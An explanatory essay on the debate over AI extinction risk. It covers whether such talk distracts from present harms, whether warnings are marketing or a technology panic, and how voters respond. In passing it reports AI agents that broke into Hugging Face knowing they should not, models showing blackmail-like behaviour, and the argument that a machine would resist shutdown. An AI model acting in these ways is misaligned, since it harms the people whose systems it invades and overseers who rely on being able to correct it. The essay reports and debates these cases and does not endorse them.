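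Journalists could use the chart to ask better questions. Derbyshire, for example, could have asked Hinton what would have to happen for a clever machine to wipe out humanity, and what might slow that process down.

The best reply to the 2025 essay comes from people who fear extinction. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, argues that AI may be so different from earlier technologies that work on alignment and governance is urgent. Bottlenecks hold back the benefits of AI more reliably than the harms, as the medical example shows. Clinical trials slow down a new drug because its maker has to ask for permission, but they wouldn't slow down someone who used AI to design a disease, or an AI system that acted without asking anyone.

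The chart is also unfair to the critics at the top left. Someone can want AI development to slow down and still believe that institutions matter. They may want it because institutions matter and adapt slowly, in which case they belong at the top right with Kapoor. That corner isn't a compromise between the camps, either. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had themselves explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*.

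Other objections come from people who don't expect superintelligence to kill anyone. Neely (2026), a consultant who likes the idea, concedes in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* that organisations which redesign themselves quickly often break controls they later wish they had kept, but argues that the tools will arrive anyway, so doing nothing isn't neutral. Watters (2026) rejected the word "normal" in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education given on 23 November. The chart also has no axis for who owns the technology and who profits from it, the subjects Lennard and Bode most want journalists to cover.

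## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023, a few weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial endorsed the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of extinction lowers concern about immediate harms. Critics have repeated this claim in every burst of publicity since. Two days after Coxon resigned, Marcus (2026) defended him in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* against false stories about his career, but wrote that constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

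Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms is a question of cause and effect, so evidence can help answer it, but people on both sides usually assert their view without citing any.

### The case for distraction

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They cite wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers out of wages. Contractors also do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data so that chatbots produce less toxic text. Hanna and Bender accuse companies of publishing research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In the summer of 2023, AI companies made voluntary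 promises to President Biden about the most significant risks. Hanna and Bender call these promises toothless and think the companies hinted at an apocalypse instead of dealing with harms people were already suffering.

Talk of extinction may distract from present harms because a legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, and senators who spend a hearing on whether AI will kill everyone aren't spending it on the software landlords use to reject tenants. Such talk also suits AI companies, because a rule about future superintelligence may cost them nothing today, while a rule about biased hiring software would cost them money now. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere in their warnings, but cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe's point that such warnings can create a convenient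 smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it.

According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, *Nature*'s editors mainly complained that the doomsday story encouraged countries to race each other, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation, and that it let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. They wanted governments to consult people who study AI's harms and communities that have suffered them. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered this request with "Sigh". That seems unfair, since people harmed by a faulty system often know things about it that its makers don't. The post's other complaint, that the editors had dismissed the danger without engaging with the arguments for it, was better. Hardly anyone would call a 10% chance of everyone dying a distraction, so the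 editors' position depends on the risk being small.

Part of Hanna and Bender's case has also aged badly. They compare chatbots to Magic 8 Balls and say chatbots can't reason, which is hard to reconcile with models that planned and carried out a break-in at Hugging Face. But their argument about attention doesn't depend on this claim, because a system that can reason can still discriminate against people.

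Critics make at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that talk of extinction makes the public care less about immediate harms, that it takes up space in the news, and that it diverts money and law-making.

### An experiment with headlines

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, writing down what they would test before collecting the data, so they couldn't pick a favorable test afterwards.

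Each experiment had four groups. One read five headlines, with short opening texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

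Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. There were three measures:

- **Capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- **Likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years.
- **Impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

In Study 1, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans about capability. They then worried that respondents were mixing up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. In Study 3, in June, they asked 4,800 Americans about capability, likelihood and impact.

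The table shows how many points reading the extinction headlines raised or lowered people's ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
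| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven figures for immediate harms are also positive, whereas they should be negative if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Only one of the six is statistically reliable, so the results don't show that extinction talk raises concern about immediate harms in general either.

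The exception is the −0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, perhaps because losing a job seems less serious just after reading about extinction. Distraction would produce a result like this. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance in a single test, but Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some flukes are to be expected in that many tests. After the correction for multiple tests, the result just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (P = 0.051).

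This result did not replicate in Study 3, where the figure was slightly positive. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that Study 3 is compatible with a fall of 0.2 points, but not one of 0.4. Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat, because it had no British participants and people rated every statement instead of one of each kind. The British participants may have reacted differently, but if I had to choose, I'd say the earlier result was more likely a fluke.

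People in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. This fits the polls. But they rated the impact of both about the same, which is strange when one outcome is the end of humanity and another is biased software. People may call anything bad "significant", in which case the impact ratings don't measure much.

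Participants read only five headlines, which takes a minute or two, so the experiments are weak evidence about the effects of years of warnings. They were online survey takers in two rich countries, and they took part more than two years before Coxon's post. A bigger problem is that people can rate every danger as serious, while legislators have limited time to debate bills. Hoes and Gilardi also had people rank dangers and offered them a petition to sign, which is closer to a real choice, but they based their test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings. They also didn't study editors, funders or legislators, whose attention the critics are mostly worried about.

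The title of their article says that extinction narratives "do not distract". Their findings are closer to Hoes's more cautious statement, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

### Space in the news

Extinction features in a small share of news coverage of AI's harms, which suggests that it isn't crowding out other harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to identify and sort 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. Harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, came up in 50.6%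 of the articles, and legal harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9%. Only 7.24% raised existential risk.

Journalists may pay more attention to everyday harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares news articles with academic papers on AI risk and finds that misinformation is a more prominent topic in the news.

This makes it hard to believe that industry leaders and celebrities are "monopolizing global discourse", as the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* puts it. But Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, and they gave a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20. Their data end almost two years before September 2026. A small share for extinction also doesn't prove that it took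 no coverage from other harms. Environmental damage appeared in 1.86% of the articles, a quarter of the figure for existential risk, and nobody knows how much coverage it would have had without the talk of extinction.

The distraction can also happen within a single story, where counting stories by topic would not detect it. Ball and the columnist Anika Collier Navaroli both object to reports that an AI had "gone rogue" at Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. People who fear extinction have as much reason as anyone to ask why the company was so careless.

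### Money and laws

The claim about money and laws matters most and is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun 2023 without the extinction statement.

Critics have some good circumstantial evidence. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a billionaire-backed funder with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that the three senators working most closely with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, on AI legislation each had one of these fellows working on AI or a related subject. A fellow in another senator's office had come directly from OpenAI. The same month, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded groups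 had recently formed in the city, most of them linked to effective altruism.

People worried about extinction had plainly bought influence, legally, but it's less clear that this led Congress to drop any measures against immediate harms. Lazzaro notes that five big technology companies had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, before most politicians had heard of AI extinction, so rules about immediate harms already had rich opponents. Congress also passed an AI law that addresses an immediate harm, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which deals with fake intimate images.

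*Examining Popular Arguments* finds little evidence of most of the supposed effects of extinction talk. Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Executives dominate discussions of AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives had similar influence without predicting human extinction. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and so isn't a neutral judge.

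The study also relies on a 2023 analysis of web searches and grants, whose author works in AI governance and admits to being closer to the people who fear extinction than to their critics. Searches for researchers and organisations that study immediate harms mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of that spring. Copyright was a possible exception, since searches for it tended to be lower when searches about extinction were higher, after allowing for general interest in AI. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on immediate harms. This evidence counts against a sudden collapse in attention or funding, but it was gathered too early to reveal a slow decline.

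Britain offers the best example of what looks like diversion. When Rishi Sunak set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, he said it would study all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told a parliamentary committee by letter that it would no longer focus on bias, which other government schemes would deal with (Kyle 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" and doubted that there was still a plan to address bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

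A government body did drop bias to concentrate on what it considered more serious. But it still covered fraud and child sexual abuse, which are immediate harms, as well as chemical weapons and the risk of AI models becoming dangerous by themselves. Kyle was putting security ahead of fairness, as people who have never thought about superintelligence also do.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, blames extinction talk for weakening European law. He points out that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in 2023, praised the American companies' voluntary rules seconds later, and went on to push for watering down the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. This sequence suggests a link, but the Act passed in 2024 with rules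 on present uses such as hiring and policing. When the Commission proposed delaying some of those rules in November 2025, it said it wanted to help European businesses compete.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, ending its measures on both bias and extreme risks. Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, has said that he was wrong about the distraction argument, and that people focused on present harms and people focused on extinction have often benefited from each other's policy efforts despite their reluctance to work together. For instance, a law that let outsiders test models before release could help them find both bias and hacking ability. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, by Brauner and Chan, similarly argues that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction.

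*Examining Popular Arguments* concedes that there are some real trade-offs between reducing present harms and preventing extinction. Removing racist material from training data might do nothing to stop a superintelligence, and a regulator with ten engineers can't assign all of them to both problems.

### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors forgot a basic rule of safety in their editorial. As Price (2024) puts it in *Big bang, low bar*, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. An earlier reply, *Nature and the machines*, called the editorial "a serious failure of judgement".

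His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while its engineers put the real figure at about one in 100. For AI that could threaten the whole species, Price suggests a much stricter limit based on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights.

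Price therefore argues that people who want to set extinction aside need to be very sure of themselves, while those who want to study it need only show that it isn't wildly improbable. Hospitals similarly investigate many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing one is much worse than a wasted test. Price takes no position on whether the danger is real, but he says that *Nature*'s editors couldn't have had the expertise to rule it out, especially when some of the field's leading scientists were worried.

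The usual objection, also made against Pascal's wager, is that someone could then block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a problem when the probabilities are tiny, but replies that the estimates people give for an AI disaster are much higher.

His rule is a good reason to study the risk, but not a guide to how much money or parliamentary time it deserves. At odds of one in 10 million, extinction would mean 800 expected deaths (8 billion ÷ 10 million), fewer than many present dangers cause. At the 5% that the typical researcher gave in the AI Impacts survey, it would mean 400 million. Whether someone can reasonably call the subject a distraction therefore depends on which of these odds they think is about right.

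The rule also doesn't address the suspicion about motives. A person could want much more research on extinction and still think that chief executives bring it up to avoid talking about hiring software. Price would prefer one community working on both kinds of risk, since the same institutions will have to regulate both.

### Whose worst case?

Another objection comes from the global South, roughly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that what counts as the "worst case" depends on culture. The fear of superintelligence rests on an idea of intelligence common among American developers. Someone who starts from Ubuntu, an African tradition in which people are persons through their relations with others, might describe intelligence and its dangers quite differently.

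Gwagwa and Mollema describe a "more realistic" worst case without a rogue machine, in which countries fail to agree on common rules, so rich countries and their companies write the rules for everyone. People elsewhere then depend on AI systems designed around other people's values and have little say in how those systems treat them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term hermeneutical injustice for cases in which people can't get others to understand what has happened to them because society lacks the concepts for it. For example, women found it hard to complain of sexual harassment before the phrase existed. Gwagwa and Mollema cite the worry that chatbots will bring foreign expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule did. Public debate has no ready name for this harm, though it has one for a machine that takes over the world.

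They don't argue directly that extinction talk is a distraction, but their view could easily lead to the complaint that such talk centres the fears of rich countries. The news data partly fit this complaint. Allaham and colleagues found that African outlets gave existential risk the least coverage of any region and harms to society the most (55.6% of articles). The study included only articles in English, so it missed much of what Africans read.

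Extinction would kill people in Lagos as surely as people in London, and Nigerians have less control over AI companies and a smaller share of the profits, so they arguably have more reason to object to the risk. The fear isn't only a Western one, since Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed the declaration on AI risk at Bletchley Park in 2023.

The objection is stronger against some of the remedies. If Washington and Beijing agreed to halt AI development, they might also delay a diagnostic tool for a district with no doctor, whose residents would have had no vote on the decision.

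## Are the warnings marketing, or another technology panic?

People could fear AI this much even if it posed no real danger. AI companies might be spreading the fear to help sell their products, or the public might be panicking about a new technology, as it once did about radio. These explanations don't fit together very well, since marketing is supposed to help a company and a panic usually hurts it, but people often make both accusations at once.

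### Why would a company call its own product deadly?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made the marketing argument in 2023, soon after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. In an essay that The Wire Science republished, he asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork". One answer was that the warning distracts people from present harms, which cost companies more to fix. He also thought that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a technology that could end the world must be very powerful, and a manager who hears the warning worries less about dying than about competitors adopting AI first.

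*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) collects similar remarks from people who know the industry. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said that if you want people to think your work is powerful, "it's a good idea to make them fear it". The paper also points out that The New York Times published a profile of Anthropic's worried staff on the day the company launched a new chatbot, Claude 2.

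The argument that the warnings are marketing returned after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), reads the warnings as insiders' claims that their own work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, agrees that the warnings can also serve as advertising. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, calls this "criti-hype", self-criticism so exaggerated that it promotes the product.

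Another version of the marketing charge is that the warnings encourage regulation that favours large companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models. A company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence much more easily than a start-up can.

### Did the fear come from people who profit?

The fear did not start with companies that stood to gain from it. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good were discussing the danger decades before companies sold chatbots, which counts against Ball's description of extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the industry's largest projects, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely.

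Academics and campaigners also gain from the warnings, through grants, book sales and invitations, but these rewards come from the audience for the warnings and have little to do with selling AI. Marketing may explain why some executives repeat the warning, but not where it came from, because companies could find the fear useful without having invented it.

Coxon's case is a good test of whether the warnings are marketing because his finances are partly known. He wrote in his thread that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". He then told Axios that Anthropic staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and that he had left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned shares just before Anthropic sold stock to the public.

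He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he had accused the company of gambling with people's lives and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI, which were unlikely to raise its share price. He also became famous, which some people want more than money.

Evan Hubinger's reply is even harder to explain as advertising. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues describe the message of "AI Panic Marketing" as a two-part boast that the company is building something godlike and investing heavily in taming it. Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said the company had no plan yet for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Companies do sometimes advertise that a product is dangerously powerful, but they don't usually add that they have no way to control it.

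### What Anthropic told investors

The warnings are supposed to impress investors, so a share sale should show whether they do. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and drafted a mock disclosure. The real prospectus became public on 26 October.

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the risk section of Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its own models had shown behaviour resembling blackmail. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company acknowledged this concern "within our organization". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe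 caused by AI.

None of this shows that Anthropic used fear to attract buyers. Companies list risks in a prospectus largely because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic played the danger down. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If warnings of extinction attracted investors, Anthropic would presumably have emphasized them more.

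But Mowshowitz also says that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic was therefore promoting the technology's power to investors while listing the danger among the risks. That fits Seymour's point about importance and investment better than the idea that fear sells.

Talk of danger can also hurt AI companies. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, treated this power as a difficulty for the share sale. After Coxon's posts, David Sacks wanted the sale halted. Public fear has also caused trouble for OpenAI. In April 2026 its policy chief said AI companies "need to do a much better job" of talking about AI, and Altman wrote, after a firebombing,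 that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*.

Nobody seems to have measured whether extinction warnings make customers more likely to buy. Jacobin's observation that the warnings haven't hurt business may be true, but people could be buying the products because the products write good code.

### What the companies lobbied for

A company gives up little by issuing a warning, so its position on binding laws is better evidence of what it wants. If the warnings are marketing, companies can be expected to talk about extinction and then oppose rules that would cost them money.

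OpenAI's record fits fairly well. Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023 and, as Calo notes, warned that OpenAI might leave Europe if the European Union's rules became too burdensome. The next year OpenAI opposed the California bill on catastrophic risk that Gavin Newsom vetoed.

Anthropic's record fits less well. It asked for changes to the same bill, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it endorsed a milder California law that makes large developers publish their safety plans. In April 2026 Fortune called Illinois the two companies' "latest battleground", this time over liability for catastrophes caused by AI. However, The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Anthropic abandoned a commitment it had promised to keep regardless of what its competitors did. The commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's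 own safety rulebook.

Self-interest could well be part of why Anthropic supports regulation. A law that binds everyone hurts Anthropic less than a promise that only Anthropic keeps, and it may hurt smaller rivals more. But if sceptics take opposition to a law as proof that a company's fear is fake, and support as proof that it wants to crush its competitors, then nothing in its record could ever count in its favour.

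### Believing it and profiting from it

Calo thinks most of the people who signed the 2023 statement were genuinely worried, and he counts some of them as friends and mentors. Sincere belief and commercial benefit can easily go together.

Suppose a hundred people start AI companies. Half think AI will be an office tool, and half think it will transform the world or destroy it. Investors put more money into the second group, because a bigger technology promises bigger profits. Ten years later, the people running the largest companies mostly believe AI could be catastrophic. They believed it before they were rich, but they are in charge partly because the belief appealed to investors.

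Self-interest is also more likely to affect some of their beliefs than others. People who sell AI clearly benefit from believing that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be a careful company like their own. It is less obvious how they benefit from believing that AI might kill everyone. Coxon agreed with his colleagues that it might, but he resigned because he no longer accepted their argument for building it.

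### The dentist and the X-ray

Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for rejecting a claim just because of where it came from. Suppose a dentist who would earn £100 for a filling tells a patient that a tooth needs one. The fee is a good reason to ask to see the X-ray or visit another dentist, but it doesn't show that the tooth is healthy. If the X-ray shows a hole, the first dentist's motives no longer matter.

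Motives matter most when people have to take someone's word. When Coxon described what his colleagues said in private, outsiders relied on his honesty, so it was fair to ask about his shares. But his shares have no bearing on the argument that a machine with almost any goal would resist being switched off, which anyone can examine without trusting him.

Marcus treats these questions separately. Although he rejects the extinction scenario, he accepted Coxon as a witness to how staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think. He also said that some of Coxon's claims were outside his expertise.

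Judging a claim by the speaker's motives can also work in the speaker's favour. Coxon gave up shares, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but hardly any evidence that he was right, since people have given up far more for false beliefs.

If a company would issue a warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence that the product is dangerous or that it is safe. The view count on Coxon's post is also not evidence of danger.

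### Who pays for the campaigns?

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues traced the funding of the groups that issued the two open letters of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter asking for a pause, had received cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of Ethereum. In 2022, Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind the AI fellows in Washington, was the main funder of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement.

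Money from the AI industry has funded both sides of the argument over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that backs candidates who want more regulation.

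Some donors are hard to assign to a side. Jaan Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and led a $124 million investment in Anthropic, so he has funded both warnings about AI and its development.

If the warnings were a sales campaign, it would be strange for the industry to spend so much fighting the rules that campaign encouraged. Calo could reply that a company would like the fear without the rules. That strategy is coherent but seems risky, because frightened voters tend to want the government to act.

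### Radio addicts

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She wrote that they consumed these dramas "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Hardly anyone worries about radio addiction now, and many parents would rather their children listened to a radio play than used their phones.

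Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this example to explain why such alarms keep returning. Orben, a psychologist, describes four stages:

1. A new technology spreads quickly, and people connect it with some social change that already worries them.
2. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they treat each technology as unlike any before it.
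4. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives and the worry moves on to that.

The first stage draws on two older ideas. The first is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives society and people can do little to steer it. This belief encourages both utopian and apocalyptic predictions, since both assume that technology determines what happens. The second is moral panic, the sociologist Stanley Cohen's term for a rapid rise in concern about a person, group or thing that seems to threaten society's values. Editors, politicians and religious leaders condemn it, and eventually the concern fades.

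Some of the technology-panic account fits the fear of AI well. ChatGPT spread faster than radio, which went from 1.5 million American sets in 1923 to 44 million in 1940. People on every side say that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone does, which is a clear case of technological determinism. Some writers have tried to start a panic on purpose. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who wrote in 2023, "We need to panic about AI". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues' claim that existential risk gets most of the attention has less support, because in the largest count of news coverage it appeared in only about 7% of articles on AI's harms.

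Other parts of Orben's theory fit the fear of AI badly. She writes mainly about children and media, and in the panics she describes, adults fear for others, usually the young, while critics tend to assume they are immune. People who fear extinction expect to die with everyone else. The early alarm about radio also came mostly from parents, doctors and journalists, whereas some of the most prominent alarm about AI has come from people who build it.

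The evidence differs too. Preston found that children who consumed more crime drama were more nervous and slept worse, but nervous children may have liked crime drama more. Researchers can run an AI model many times and see whether it ignores a restriction. Such tests provide better evidence of bad behaviour, but they fall far short of showing that AI will wipe out humanity.

Orben doesn't conclude that people should relax. In later work described by the University of Cambridge, she and a co-author complain that research on digital harms is too slow for governments to hold technology companies to account.

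### Which alarms were right?

INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, gives the usual argument from history. English textile workers smashed machines to save their jobs, early customers exaggerated the dangers of electricity, and critics thought television would make people violent. These technologies all turned out to be hugely useful, so, the argument goes, AI is probably just the latest bogeyman. A reader adds in a comment that Scientific American complained in 1859 that chess wasted valuable time. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on psychologists' own bias against technology, concludes more generally that early concerns repeatedly turn out to be overinflated as technologies spread.

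This is a fair reason to be suspicious of any new alarm. But a list of false alarms can't show how often alarms are false, because it leaves out the true ones. The textile workers were also right about their own trade. Handloom weavers' wages fell by more than half within a generation, although their grandchildren would be better off.

Some warnings that a technology endangered everyone have proved right. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned that lead in petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the public noticed. The industry said leaded petrol was safe, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. The chairman of DuPont, which made the gases, reportedly called this "a science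 fiction tale". Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the gases two years later.

Experts have also raised false alarms about their own work. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose heat too quickly to keep going. In the 1970s biologists paused some experiments that combined genes from different species because they feared epidemics. They later resumed the experiments under safety rules, and no such epidemics occurred.

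These four cases resemble the fear of superintelligence more than the fear of radio does, because the people who raised the alarm were scientists who could describe how the harm would happen. Two of the four warnings were right, but four hand-picked examples don't give a success rate. A calculation or measurement that other scientists could check settled three of the cases, but nobody has one that shows whether superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

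No past warning of human extinction has come true, but if one had, nobody would be alive to write about it.

Jones's list of failed predictions includes Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast that people would soon walk on Mars. These are good reasons to distrust technology executives' timelines. But these predictions promised benefits, so their failure counts at least as much against Altman's promise of "universal extreme wealth" as against warnings of doom.

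### "Fear sells"

In a September essay for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert explains the spread of the fear without accusing anyone of dishonesty. "Fear sells", he writes, because it is the simplest story and people can't look away from it. He regrets that the most extreme version reached the public. He thinks AI could cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on essential services. He also thinks the talk of extinction leaves little room for people who worry about such disasters but not about the end of humanity.

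Lambert disagrees with Coxon and Hubinger mainly over recursive self-improvement. He says they expect a runaway process because AI is improving fast, this progress depends heavily on AI tools, and the tools already surpass humans in some fields, such as mathematics.

Lambert thinks the conclusion goes too far. AI companies also depend on people to build models and decide what to spend computing power on, and faster coding doesn't remove those bottlenecks. He expects AI to remain much stronger in mathematics and programming than in intuition and creativity. He calls his alternative "lossy self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI, but with smaller returns than its believers expect. In a runaway process, he would expect efficiency gains to build on each other and drastically shrink the size and cost of models, but in September he hadn't seen this happen.

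This objection is much better than calling the warning a sales pitch, because it challenges a specific part of the argument and can be checked against evidence. Its weakest part is the claim about intuition and creativity, since people who said what AI couldn't do have often had to revise the list. Anthropic's prospectus is also relevant to the bottlenecks. According to Nolan, the company told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". That doesn't refute Lambert, who expects AI to help with research, but it suggests that the human share of the work is shrinking.

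A reader of the essay replied that the danger doesn't depend on self-improvement. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and an outside investigation found that they knew they weren't supposed to. Lambert is less worried by such incidents, because the agents were still trying to finish the task people had given them. The reader answered that somebody will eventually give an AI system a badly worded or malicious task, and the system's obedience will then be the problem, as it was in Wiener's bottle factory.

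They agree more about the companies. Lambert writes that OpenAI didn't know about some of its models' hacks for weeks, and he suspects that other leading companies aren't watching closely enough either. He doubts the companies' caution will last, because they need the revenue.

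## What does the fear lead people to do?

Most people who expect AI to destroy humanity do very little about it. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% chose AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, exactly a quarter of voters thought humanity could go extinct but didn't put AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of everyone else who put AI in their top two. These shares are rough because of rounding.

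The poll's title overstates the result by saying that these voters "don't care". Someone with a sick parent and rising rent may put healthcare and prices first and still care whether humanity survives. Voters may also think extinction is likely but a long way off. Or they may see no difference between the parties on AI, so the issue can't help them choose a candidate.

### Why don't believers act on it?

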